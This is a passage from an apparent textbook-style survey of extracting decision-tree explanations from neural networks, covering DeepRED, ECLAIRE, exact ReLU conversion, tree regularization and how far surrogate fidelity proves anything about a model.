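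DeepRED also often failed to finish. Of 141 runs, 65 (46%) exceeded the limit of 24 hours or 10,000 MB of memory. On a network that recognised the digit 1 in images with 784 pixels, only 4 of 21 runs finished, and those 4 could not have finished if inputs had not been removed first.

### Why the rules multiply

Most of the failed runs ran out of memory while substituting rules. If a rule has $k$ tests and each test can be satisfied in $q$ ways, substitution produces $q^k$ rules. A rule with four tests and five ways to satisfy each becomes $5^4 = 625$ rules. If each of those ways consists of three tests, every new rule has 12 tests. With five ways to satisfy each test again, substituting the next layer turns each rule into $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, for a total of about 153 billion. Many of these rules may be impossible or redundant, but the computer has to generate them before it can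 check and delete them.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this multiplication by replacing each hidden-layer rule as a whole, instead of one test at a time. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, would take the rule "if $b_1 > 0.5$ and $b_2 \le 0.3$, predict flood", find the training days on which both tests hold, and fit one tree that predicts from rain and level whether both hold. Each path that ends in "both hold" becomes a rule for predicting a flood. If one hidden-layer rule leads to five input rules and another to seven, the total is 12.

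ECLAIRE extracts rules from each hidden layer separately and expresses them directly in terms of the inputs, so errors in one layer's trees don't carry over to the next. It pools the rules from all layers, and when an input satisfies several rules, it combines their predictions by voting. For $d$ hidden layers, $N$ training examples and at most $m$ units per layer, its running time with C5.0, the successor to C4.5, grows no faster than $dN^3m$, while DeepRED's can grow exponentially with the depth of the network. ECLAIRE is faster, but unlike DeepRED it doesn't show step by step how each layer depends on the one below.

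Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that used C5.0, and with a C5.0 tree fitted directly to the network's predictions. The networks had two to five hidden layers. Each cell gives the mean fidelity, number of rules and extraction time over five splits of the data.

| Task | Direct C5.0 tree | DeepRED with C5.0 | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial XOR problem | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
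| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| Neutrinos (MiniBooNE) | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
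| Printed letters | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

ECLAIRE matched or beat DeepRED's fidelity everywhere, usually with far fewer rules. Compared with the direct tree, it gained only 0.1 to 2 percentage points of fidelity on the four real problems with two classes, and it needed about two to ten times as many rules. On the letters it did worse than the direct tree. The letter scores depend heavily on the tree algorithm. With CART in place of C5.0, the direct tree reached 85.2% with 1,094 rules and ECLAIRE 85.3% with 3,706. For readable rules, the direct tree seems the better choice on all five real tasks.

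The XOR problem is the exception. Each example had ten random inputs, and the correct answer depended only on the first two. ECLAIRE's rules seldom tested the other eight, but many of DeepRED's did, despite a fidelity of 88.1%. Anyone who took the variables in DeepRED's rules as causes would therefore have included many that had no influence on the answer.

DeepRED's rule sets also varied widely in size. On the XOR problem, the standard deviation was about 16,000 rules, larger than the mean. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the substitution step. Decision trees are sensitive to small changes in their data, and substitution multiplies the resulting differences in the number of rules.

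### Converting a network exactly

DeepRED and ECLAIRE fit trees to samples of activations, so their rules are generally approximate. For some networks, an exact tree can be computed from the weights without fitting.

Rectified linear units, or ReLUs, are a very common type of hidden unit. A ReLU outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If $z$ is positive, the unit is on and outputs $z$. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, a network built from ReLUs only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a linear formula in the inputs. The inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a linear region.

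The following network has two hidden units. It forecasts floods from rain $r$ in millimetres and river level $\ell$ in metres:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; r + 10\ell - 30), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; r - 20), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2 - 10.$$

The network predicts a flood if its score $s$ is above zero. Its two hidden units have four possible on-off patterns, and each pattern gives a linear formula for $s$.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score $s$ | Network predicts a flood if |
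|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $-10$ | never |
| off | on | $r - 30$ | never |
| on | off | $r + 10\ell - 40$ | $r + 10\ell > 40$ |
| on | on | $2r + 10\ell - 60$ | $2r + 10\ell > 60$ |

The second row never gives a flood. $h_1$ is off only if $r + 10\ell \le 30$, so with a level of zero or more, rain is at most 30 mm and the score cannot be positive.

To build the tree, we test whether each unit is on and then whether the score is positive. If $h_1$ is off, the answer is always "no flood", so that branch can stop early.

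```
rain + 10 × level above 30?
├── no:  predict no flood
└── yes: rain above 20?
         ├── no:  rain + 10 × level above 40?
         │        ├── no:  predict no flood
         │        └── yes: predict flood
         └── yes: 2 × rain + 10 × level above 60?
                  ├── no:  predict no flood
                  └── yes: predict flood
```

On a day with 24 mm of rain and a level of 2.1 m, the network computes $h_1 = 15$, $h_2 = 4$ and $s = 9$, so it predicts a flood. The tree also predicts a flood, because rain plus ten times the level is 45, rain is above 20, and the last sum is 69. The tree and the network make the same prediction on every other possible day too.

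The same method works for deeper networks. Leaving out the constants, a network with two hidden layers computes

$$f(x) = W_3 A_2 W_2 A_1 W_1 x,$$

where each matrix $W$ holds the weights of one layer, and each $A$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Once the tree has tested all the units in the first layer, $A_1$ is known, and $W_2 A_1 W_1$ is simply a matrix of weights on the original inputs. The tree can therefore test the second-layer units with weighted sums of the inputs as well, although the weights differ from branch to branch. If the last layer applies a smooth curve to produce a probability, the leaf's linear formula goes through that curve at the end.

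In principle, $n$ units have $2^n$ on-off patterns, so 20 units have 1,048,576. Most of these may be impossible. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. The $k$-th line crosses at most $k-1$ earlier lines, so it adds at most $k$ regions. Twenty lines therefore produce at most

$$1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 211$$

regions. A tree that leaves out impossible branches needs at most 211 leaves for the patterns of these 20 units, instead of more than a million.

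The limit rises quickly with the number of inputs. For $d$ inputs it is $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$. A three-hour window of rain and river level has six inputs, so 20 first-layer units could have up to 60,460 patterns.

### EC-DT and RENTT

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turned this idea into an algorithm called EC-DT. It builds a tree with one level for each hidden unit, converts each path into a rule, and deletes any rule whose tests contradict each other. They tried it on 20 tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of five units each. Fidelity was 100% on every task, as expected for an exact method. Ten units allow 1,024 patterns, but the final trees averaged between 10 and 282 rules, depending on the task.

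Tests on weighted sums can make a tree much smaller. Two of the tasks involved a simulated sheepdog that gathered sheep and drove them to a target. For gathering, the exact tree had 232 rules, while a C5 tree with one-input tests had 791 rules and 94.2% fidelity. For driving, the exact tree had 282 rules, while the C5 tree had 1,098 rules and 92.7% fidelity. The C5 trees were larger because they had to approximate slanted boundaries with many small steps.

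EC-DT becomes impractical as networks grow, because it considers every pattern before deleting the impossible ones. For networks trained on particle-physics data, the conversion took 1.94 seconds with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes with 20, and about 24 days with 30. Each additional ten units multiplied the time by roughly a thousand, as we would expect if each unit doubles the number of patterns.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, greatly reduced the conversion time by building only the branches that the available data reach. Their algorithm, RENTT, runs the data through the network and records the on-off patterns that occur among the hidden units. On three small classification problems, its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units raised to the power of 1.3 to 1.5. From this trend, they estimate that converting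 a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes. Memory is a bigger obstacle than time, because the conversion would need an estimated 31 to 630 GB.

RENTT's tree is guaranteed to be complete only for patterns that occurred in the data used to build it. If engineers build the tree from autumn days, it may have no branch for a spring day with little rain and a high river. They can add the branch from the network's weights, but only if they have kept the network. Such gaps can exist even when the tree's fidelity on the original data is 100%.

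Monke and colleagues also derived the conversion for recurrent networks, which pass activations from one time step to the next. The weights stay the same, but a unit can be on at one step and off at the next, so the tree must test it again at every step. This multiplies the tree's depth by the number of time steps, compared with a similar feedforward network. Ten recurrent units that process 24 hourly measurements need 240 levels, with $2^{240}$ conceivable on/off patterns. An automaton, a different kind of rule system for sequences, can avoid this repetition by returning to the same states. The recurrent conversion has so far only been derived, since the published RENTT code handles only fully connected feedforward networks.

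The method also requires hidden units whose response curves are made of straight segments. Smooth curves such as tanh must be approximated by several segments, and each additional segment adds branches. The conversion cannot reproduce a transformer exactly, because attention, its central operation, multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input. This makes a transformer nonlinear even when its on-off pattern is fixed. Kong and colleagues use a transformer for causal discovery.

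### Exact but unreadable

An exact tree can be harder to understand than a rough approximation. One of the EC-DT tasks was to decide from the red, green and blue values of a pixel, each between 0 and 255, whether it showed human skin. A C5 tree fitted to the network's answers contained this rule:

- If blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231, predict skin.

A corresponding rule in the exact tree has 11 tests, each on a weighted sum of all three colours. One of them is

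$$-0.47\,B + 1.51\,G + 0.04\,R > -5.23.$$

The path has 11 tests because it has to determine the state of each of the network's ten hidden units and its one output. A person can compute the sums, but would struggle to say which colours count as skin. C5's rules were simpler, but their average fidelity was 91.9%, and each tree had about 48 of them, compared with 29 in the exact tree.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a compromise called Extended C-Net, which fits a C5 tree to the last hidden layer and then uses the network's weights to rewrite the tests in terms of the inputs. On the skin data, it produced only about eight rules, averaging five tests each, with a fidelity of 92.6%. But these tests are still weighted sums, so the shorter list of rules was not necessarily easier to read. Nguyen and colleagues found a colour map of the regions more helpful, which works for three colour inputs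 but not for a window with dozens of past measurements.

Exact trees can also contain tests that don't affect the prediction. The two-unit flood network never predicts a flood when $h_1$ is off, so in that case the tree doesn't need to test $h_2$. We could remove that test by hand, but finding all such redundancies in a large network takes additional work. If a tree tests every unit, readers may mistake an unimportant test for a meaningful condition.

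Exact conversion helps with the question of causes because it rules out fitting as the source of a mistake. On the patterns it covers, a complete exact tree computes the same output as the network, so if the tree relies on an upstream gauge instead of the rain, the network does too. But a variable can appear in almost every test with a small weight, so its presence in the tree is weak evidence of how much the forecast depends on it.

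Monke and colleagues consider their trees too complex to understand directly, and summarise them with attribution scores. The linear formula in a leaf gives each input two scores. An input's effect is its weight, and its contribution is that weight multiplied by the input's value. On the flood day with 24 mm of rain and a level of 2.1 m, the formula is $s = 2r + 10\ell - 60$. Rain has an effect of 2 and a contribution of 48, while the level has an effect of 10 and a contribution of 21. Rain therefore ranks first by contribution but second by effect. Measuring the level in centimetres instead of metres would reduce its effect to 0.1 without changing its contribution.

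## Training a network so that a small tree can follow it

Ordinary training rewards a network only for accurate predictions, so the tree needed to describe it can be large. Tree regularization also penalizes the network during training for needing a large tree. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, mainly for time series. The 2018 conference version of this paper is Kong and colleagues' only rule-based example.

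Networks with different weights can predict about equally well, and the method relies on this. If some of them are easier to describe with a tree, training can aim for one of those.

### Penalising long paths

The penalty is based on average path length, the mean number of tests a tree applies before it predicts. In the two-test flood tree, a day with 30 mm of rain or less needs one test and a wetter day needs two. Seven of the ten spring days need one test and three need two, so the average path length is 1.3. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the number of nodes because a person working through a prediction follows only one path. A tree with a few long branches for unusual cases can still be quick to use.

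Training minimises

$$\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\text{loss}(y_{nt},\hat y_{nt})+\lambda\,\Omega(W),$$

where $y_{nt}$ is the true label of sequence $n$ at time $t$, $\hat y_{nt}$ is the network's predicted probability, and $W$ stands for all the network's weights. The loss is small when the network gives the true label a high probability. $\Omega(W)$ is the average path length of a tree fitted to the network's yes-or-no predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is zero, training is ordinary. If it is very large, the network ends up giving the same answer to every input, because a tree for such a network needs no tests.

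Training takes small steps along the gradient, which shows how the total would change if each weight changed slightly. But $\Omega$ has no useful gradient. A slight change in the weights usually changes none of the yes-or-no predictions, so the tree stays the same. Occasionally a prediction flips and the path length jumps.

Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network, which takes all the weights of the first as its input and estimates the average path length. Its estimate, $\hat\Omega(W)$, changes smoothly and so has a gradient. The procedure is:

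1. Run the main network on the training inputs and convert its probabilities to yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a tree to these predictions, prune it and measure its average path length.
3. Store the current weights and the measured length as one example for the second network.
4. At intervals, retrain the second network on the recent examples.
5. Adjust the main network's weights to reduce the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times the estimated length.

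With $J$ stored examples, the second network minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(W_j)-\hat\Omega(W_j,\xi)\big)^2+\epsilon\lVert\xi\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\xi$ stands for its own weights and the last term keeps them small. This is a lot to ask of it. One of the main networks had 41,400 weights, and Wu and colleagues typically used 100 examples on real data. To get more, they generated random weights and took others from separate training runs. They also dropped old examples, which describe a network that has since changed.

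A small problem with two inputs shows the effect of the tree penalty. Wu and colleagues drew 500 points in a square, labelled them by whether they lay above a parabola, and flipped some labels near the curve. L1 and L2, the usual penalties on the size of the weights, gave either complicated boundaries or nearly straight, inaccurate ones. The tree penalty gave a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, which a small tree can copy.

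### Results on sequences

For time series, Wu and colleagues used recurrent networks built from gated recurrent units (GRUs). The numbers that a GRU network passes from one step to the next are its hidden state. The new state is a mixture of the old state and a candidate $\tilde h_t$ computed from the old state and the current input:

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\,h_{t-1}+z_t\,\tilde h_t.$$

The network computes each $z_t$, a number between 0 and 1. While $z_t$ stays near 0, the old state persists, so the network can retain information about an event for many steps.

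They tested the method on four kinds of sequence:

- **Synthetic data:** 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 yes-or-no features at each step. A process with five hidden states generates the first seven features, and an unrelated process generates the other seven, which are noise. The label is 1 if the first process is in its first state and the first feature is on.
- **Sepsis:** hourly records of 35 vital signs and laboratory results for 11,786 intensive-care patients. The network predicts five outcomes, including death in hospital and mechanical ventilation.
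- **HIV:** records of 53,236 patients at intervals of four to six months, with 40 measurements and 15 outcomes.
- **Speech:** 6,303 recorded sentences. The network predicts at each step whether the speaker is producing a stop consonant, such as "b" or "g".

AUC measures prediction quality as the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC figures below are for the networks, and the path lengths are for the trees that imitate them. For sepsis and HIV, the path length is the total across the trees for several outcomes.

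| Task | Hidden units | Penalty λ | Network's AUC | Reported path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 20 | none | 0.934 | 37.1 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 7,000 | 0.944 | 22.5 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 9,000 | 0.906 | 9.1 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 10,000 | 0.828 | 3.4 |
| Sepsis, ventilation | 100 | none | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| Sepsis, ventilation | 100 | 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| Sepsis, ventilation | 100 | 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
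| Sepsis, ventilation | 5 | none | 0.880 | 45.4 |
| HIV, mortality | 100 | none | 0.822 | 67.2 |
| HIV, mortality | 100 | 2,000 | 0.817 | 49.8 |
| HIV, mortality | 100 | 5,000 | 0.758 | 23.9 |
| Speech | 75 | none | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| Speech | 75 | 100 | 0.891 | 40.1 |
| Speech | 75 | 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Speech | 1 | none | 0.917 | 42.6 |

On the synthetic task, a moderate penalty improved the predictions and made the trees smaller, probably because it limited overfitting. For HIV mortality, the path length fell by a quarter with almost no loss in predictive performance. The loss was larger for sepsis, where halving the total path length reduced the AUC for ventilation from 0.878 to 0.834.

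Wu and colleagues compared their penalty mainly with L1 and L2 penalties. Their penalty gave higher AUC for small trees, by 0.05 to 0.1 on sepsis and speech. A smaller network without a penalty is a tougher comparison. On sepsis, an unpenalised network with 5 hidden units had a higher AUC than the penalised 100-unit network on all five outcomes, and its trees were slightly smaller. On speech, even an unpenalised network with a single hidden unit did better than the 75-unit network with λ at 100, at a similar path length. The penalty has a clearer advantage for trees smaller than any from the unpenalised networks, such as the speech tree with a path length of 28.4.

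The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task. This agreement, called fidelity, was lowest for predicting death in hospital, at 81%. Fidelity was 85% for speech, 88% for the synthetic task and 90% for ventilation.

A specialist in sepsis treatment found the ventilation tree sensible because its tests concerned breathing, such as respiration rate and blood oxygen. The mortality tree was stranger because it predicted a high risk of death for some young patients without organ failure and a low risk for some young patients with organ failure. This led to hypotheses about unrecorded variables that might have affected training. The tree was useful because it exposed these odd predictions, although one specialist's opinion is limited evidence that such trees help clinicians in general.

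Wu and colleagues also combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model (HMM), a simpler model that assigns each time step to one of a fixed number of states. The HMM makes a prediction and the GRU corrects it. For ventilation, this hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 with a path length of 28, compared with 60 for a GRU alone. But the tree describes only the GRU's correction, so a reader must also understand the HMM. At a path length of zero, the HMM makes the entire prediction, so the tree explains none of it.

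Strong penalties made the trees fairly stable. On the synthetic task, 7 of 10 training runs from different starting weights gave trees with identical structures, and the other 3 trees shared many of the same tests. (λ for this experiment is 7,000 in the main text but 1,000 in the appendix.) With a very weak penalty, the trees varied widely. But two years later, several of the same researchers wrote that repeated runs often led to different solutions, which made the method unreliable.

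### The trees had no past values

A GRU's prediction can depend on the whole sequence so far, so it matters which inputs its tree received. In a later version of the paper, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2019) showed the trees for the synthetic data with the number of examples at each node. Each tree starts with 5,000 examples, which matches 100 sequences of 50 steps, so each example is one time step. The tests are labelled with names such as X[0] and X[3], which identify a feature but not a time. Each test therefore uses one of the 14 features of the current step.

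The speech experiment must also have used one example per time step. Its trees needed at least 5,000 examples in every leaf, but there were only 3,697 training recordings. The recordings average 614 steps each, which gives about 2.3 million time steps in total.

In the rain and river series from the first section, the rain is 0 mm and the level is 1.0 m at both hour 1 and hour 3. The level is still 1.0 m at hour 2 but rises to 1.6 m by hour 4, because 12 mm of rain fell at hour 2. A GRU can use that earlier rain to make different forecasts at hours 1 and 3, but a tree that tests only current values must make the same forecast at both. Some of the disagreement between Wu and colleagues' trees and networks may therefore come from the missing history, and adding more tests on current values would not remove that part.

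The trees' window was a single time step, which is the only reason they could not express a delay between a cause and its effect. This weakens the paper as support for Kong and colleagues' claim.

The path lengths reported for the synthetic trees seem too long. A path never needs to test the same yes-or-no feature twice, so with 14 features it has at most 14 tests, yet the reported averages go up to 37.1. Wu and colleagues' appendix also calls the measure "node count", which might explain the discrepancy. The printed tree for λ = 1 has 19 nodes, but its leaf counts give an average of only about three tests. The reported lengths are still useful for comparing trees on the same task, but "9.1" may not mean nine tests per prediction.

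### A visible sign of a hidden state

The label in the synthetic task depends on a hidden state that the tree cannot test. The smallest printed tree has this rule, with the features numbered from 0:

- If feature 0 is on, feature 3 is on and feature 4 is off, predict 1.

The test on feature 0 is part of the true rule. The other two tests, on features 3 and 4, stand in for the hidden state. Feature 4 is never on in the first state, so that state is ruled out whenever feature 4 is on. Feature 3 is on half the time in the first state, and presumably the other states seldom produce the same combination of features. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) write in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that this tree recovers the true process that generated the labels.

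If feature 3 is on only half the time in the first state, a rule that requires it will miss about half of the steps where the label should be 1. The hidden state also produces the features, so switching feature 3 on from outside would change the rule's prediction without changing the state or the label. A tree that predicts floods could also use a sign in place of a cause. If nobody recorded how wet the ground was, the tree could use a high river today instead, which might be a good sign of wet ground without being the reason for it.

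The penalty removed some misleading variables from the tree. In the tree for λ = 1, three of the nine tests use noise features, which have no influence on the label. In the tree for λ = 800, one test uses a noise feature, and in the smallest tree none do.

### A separate tree for each region

A single small tree may not be able to describe a network that treats different groups of inputs differently. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) let experts divide the inputs into regions, then fit a separate tree to the network in each. In intensive care, for example, the regions might be patients with low, medium and high organ failure scores.

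Penalising the sum of the regions' path lengths worked badly because training could reduce the sum by making the network give one answer throughout an easy region while a hard region stayed complicated. Penalising only the region with the longest paths avoided this, but training took about nine times as long, apparently because two regions alternated as the most complex.

Their solution, sparsemax, gives weight only to the few most complex regions. It subtracts a threshold from every path length and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights add up to 1. For path lengths of 6.0, 5.6 and 2.0, the threshold is 5.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The penalty then acts on the first two regions together and not on the third.

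Each region needs its own second network to estimate path length, so unreliable estimates became a bigger problem. The estimates were unreliable partly because the tree-fitting software considered a random selection of features at each split, so it could return different trees for the same network. Keeping the random choices the same each time cut the average squared error of the estimates from 0.116 to 0.024. In another comparison, mixing recent sets of weights to create more training examples cut the error from 0.069 to 0.015. Pruning subtrees that did not improve the predictions also helped.

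On an artificial problem with five regions, the unpenalised network had 83.0% accuracy and an average path length of 17.9. A single-tree penalty gave 84.5% and 6.3, while the regional penalty gave 93.1% and 8.2. On four public data sets and two medical ones, the regional trees' fidelity was between 87.6% and 91.0%. These experiments used feedforward networks, and the intensive-care network received a patient's current measurements instead of a sequence. The results show that regions can make small trees more practical, but provide no evidence about delays.

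### A penalty without a second network

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, avoid estimating path length altogether. They penalise the weights directly:

$$\Omega(W)=\lambda_1\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert_1+\lambda_{\text{orth}}\sum_l\lVert W_l^{\top}W_l-I\rVert_1.$$

$W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, with one column for each unit. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries. The first term pushes weights towards zero. The second is zero when every column has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others.

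A hidden unit might switch on when rain plus ten times the river level exceeds 30. This boundary is slanted, so tests on one input at a time reproduce it poorly. If training pushes the weight on the river level to zero, the unit depends on rain alone, and a single threshold can reproduce the switch. But if every unit lost that weight, the network would not use the river level at all. The second term makes this less likely by encouraging units to use different inputs.

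This penalty has an ordinary gradient and is much faster. On the three data sets where Schaaf and colleagues could compare the two methods, tree regularization took 30 to 73 times as long. On their other five data sets, they could not get tree regularization to produce smaller trees reliably, and they suggest that the many adjustable settings of the two networks may be the reason.

With the new penalty, fidelity rose from 81% to 92% on a large set of hospital records for diabetes patients and from 89% to 94% on Titanic passengers, and stayed at 98% on mushrooms. The penalty did poorly on the parabola problem, where tree regularization did well. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that it needs more than two features to choose from, and data that suit boundaries parallel to the axes.

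High fidelity did not guarantee a stable explanation, because training from different starting weights produced different networks. Ten networks were trained this way, and a tree was extracted from each. For one strength of the penalty on the diabetes data, the trees' average fidelity was 98%, but all ten agreed on only 59% of test examples.

Very small trees could also be uninformative. One tree for the mushroom data tested only whether a mushroom had no odour. Schaaf and colleagues preferred a tree with an average path length of 6.1, which showed how several features combine. They tested only feedforward networks and left recurrent ones to future work.

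### Explanation or replacement

A tree from a penalised network describes that network, which may behave differently from one trained without the penalty. In the synthetic experiment, the network with λ = 1 predicted the label 1 at 1,103 of the 5,000 steps, while the network behind the smallest tree predicted it at 587. The 516 steps of difference are exactly those where feature 3 was off. The stronger penalty had changed the network's predictions until a rule with three tests could reproduce them.

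A hospital therefore can't use tree regularization to explain a network it already has. It would have to train a new one and explain that instead. This is reasonable if the new network predicts as well and the hospital is willing to switch.

The hospital might then ask why it should keep the network instead of using the tree. If the tree matches the network's predictions for 90% of patients, the network can be more accurate only on the other 10%, and for those patients the tree gives the wrong account of the network's prediction. Wu and colleagues accept this trade-off in *Optimizing for Interpretability*. They call a fidelity of 1 undesirable in some sense, because they want the network to do better than a small tree on difficult cases. But doctors may need explanations most in those cases.

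Other researchers build a tree into the network. Neural-backed decision trees replace a network's last layer with a tree, so the tree takes part in every prediction. In the 2021 journal version of *Optimizing for Interpretability*, Wu and colleagues describe their penalty as a softer, complementary alternative that encourages a network to behave like a tree without forcing it to.

For causal discovery, replacing the network would do no harm in itself, since the researcher trains it only to find out which series matter. The risk is that the penalty on tree size may lead the network to drop a cause. If rain and an upstream gauge predict a flood almost equally well, a network that uses both may need a larger tree than a network that uses one. The penalty then favours dropping one of them, regardless of which one causes the flood.

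## What agreement between tree and network proves

Researchers judge most surrogate trees by fidelity, but high fidelity can mean very little when one output is common. Suppose a bank uses a network to flag risky loan applications, and it flags 70 out of 1,000. A tree with no tests, which always outputs "no", matches the network on the other 930 applications and so has a fidelity of 93%, although it reproduces none of the 70 warnings.

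One correction is to compare the tree with that constant answer. If $F$ is the tree's fidelity and $b$ is the share of the most common output, the tree's tests remove a net share of

$$\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

of the constant tree's disagreements. For a tree with 95% fidelity to the bank's network, this is $0.02/0.07$, or about 29%.

Overall fidelity also averages over the leaves. If 900 applicants reach a leaf with 99% fidelity and 100 reach a leaf with 60%, overall fidelity is 95.1%, but the tree disagrees with the network on 40 of the 100 applicants in the second leaf. State and colleagues therefore give each leaf its own fidelity, which they use as the confidence of its rule.

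Comparing only labels ignores the network's probabilities, so a 51% risk and a 99% risk both count as "yes". *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), which covers explanations built from concepts rather than trees, recommends measuring a surrogate's error on all of a model's outputs.

The choice of inputs matters too, as the artificial credit-card clients showed. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices from data in the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's R² with the network was about 0.65 in that range, 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth and about 0.65 again for the highest-income tenth. In the middle range, the surrogate predicted real prices worse than the network did, with a typical error of 0.72 against 0.52. For the highest-income tenth it predicted them better, with an error of 0.84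 against 0.93. An R² of about 0.65 therefore didn't indicate which of the two predicted prices better.

A tree and a network that agree on every input in a test set may still disagree on other inputs. If they agree on all $n$ randomly drawn inputs, then at 95% confidence their true rate of disagreement could be as high as about $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 applicants. This bound holds only for applicants from the same population as those tested.

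### Two trees with the same fidelity

Suppose the bank fits two trees to its network. The income tree classifies applicants as risky if they earn less than 20,000 a year, and the district tree does so if they live in Northside, a poor district. Most low-income applicants live there, so the two trees nearly always give the same result.

| Income below 20,000 | Lives in Northside | Network's answer | Applicants |
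|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | risky | 60 |
| yes | no | risky | 5 |
| no | yes | risky | 5 |
| yes | no | not risky | 5 |
| no | yes | not risky | 5 |
| no | no | not risky | 920 |

Each tree disagrees with the network on ten applicants, so both have a fidelity of 99%, but they would lead people to different conclusions. Someone who saw the income tree would think the network judges whether applicants can afford the loan, and might advise a rejected applicant to reapply after a pay rise. Someone who saw the district tree would think the network discriminates by neighbourhood, and might report the bank.

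Given the table, the network could be using income, district, both, or something else that varies with them, such as savings. To test whether it uses the district, the bank can change only the district in an application and run the network again. If the answer changes, the network uses the district. If the answer stays the same across a large and varied set of applications, the district probably has little effect. Some edited applications may be unlike any real one, which limits the test.

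Real data also allow very different rules that work equally well. In *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz gives two rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms in a standard data set. One requires a foul odour and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The other requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, whatever the odour, and covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The rules come from the true labels, but for the mushrooms they cover, both would also match any network that classified every mushroom correctly.

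*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that a surrogate with 100% fidelity can still rely on an input that the model ignores. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 if $x_2 \geq 0$, and the surrogate outputs 1 if $x_1 \geq 0$. They agree on every example, but the surrogate tests only $x_1$, which the model ignores.

### Outputs, inputs and computation

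An explanation of a network could be correct in three respects, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Property | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | The tree and the network give the same answer to the same input | Compare their answers on many inputs |
| Same inputs used | An input affects the tree's answer if and only if it affects the network's | Edit one input at a time and rerun both |
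| Same internal computation | The tree and the network reach the answer through the same intermediate steps | Examine and alter the network's hidden units |

Fidelity is direct evidence only that the tree and the network give the same outputs on inputs like those in the test. If they agreed on every conceivable input, including unrealistic ones, they would also have to use the same variables, because any edit that changed one's output would change the other's. Agreement on realistic data doesn't establish this, because such data may contain no cases that separate the effects of two correlated variables.

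Even if a tree and a network agreed on every input, that would not prove that they compute the answer the same way. For example, the network that checked for an odd number of "yes" inputs combined them in pairs, while an equivalent tree would test them one at a time.

Confusing these properties can lead to a false accusation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other inputs that are correlated with race. A surrogate that includes race could then reproduce the scores well but misrepresent how COMPAS computes them.

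### A misleading surrogate can win trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani studied the opposite mistake, a surrogate that makes an objectionable model look acceptable. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States and asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should or should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

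The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and leaving out the two features the students wanted. The model was a set of rules, so they could show it directly to some participants. They also produced three surrogate rule sets, using an algorithm that can forbid some features and favour others. Each of 41 participants saw either the model or one surrogate, with a warning that the rules were correlational and not causal, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

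| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
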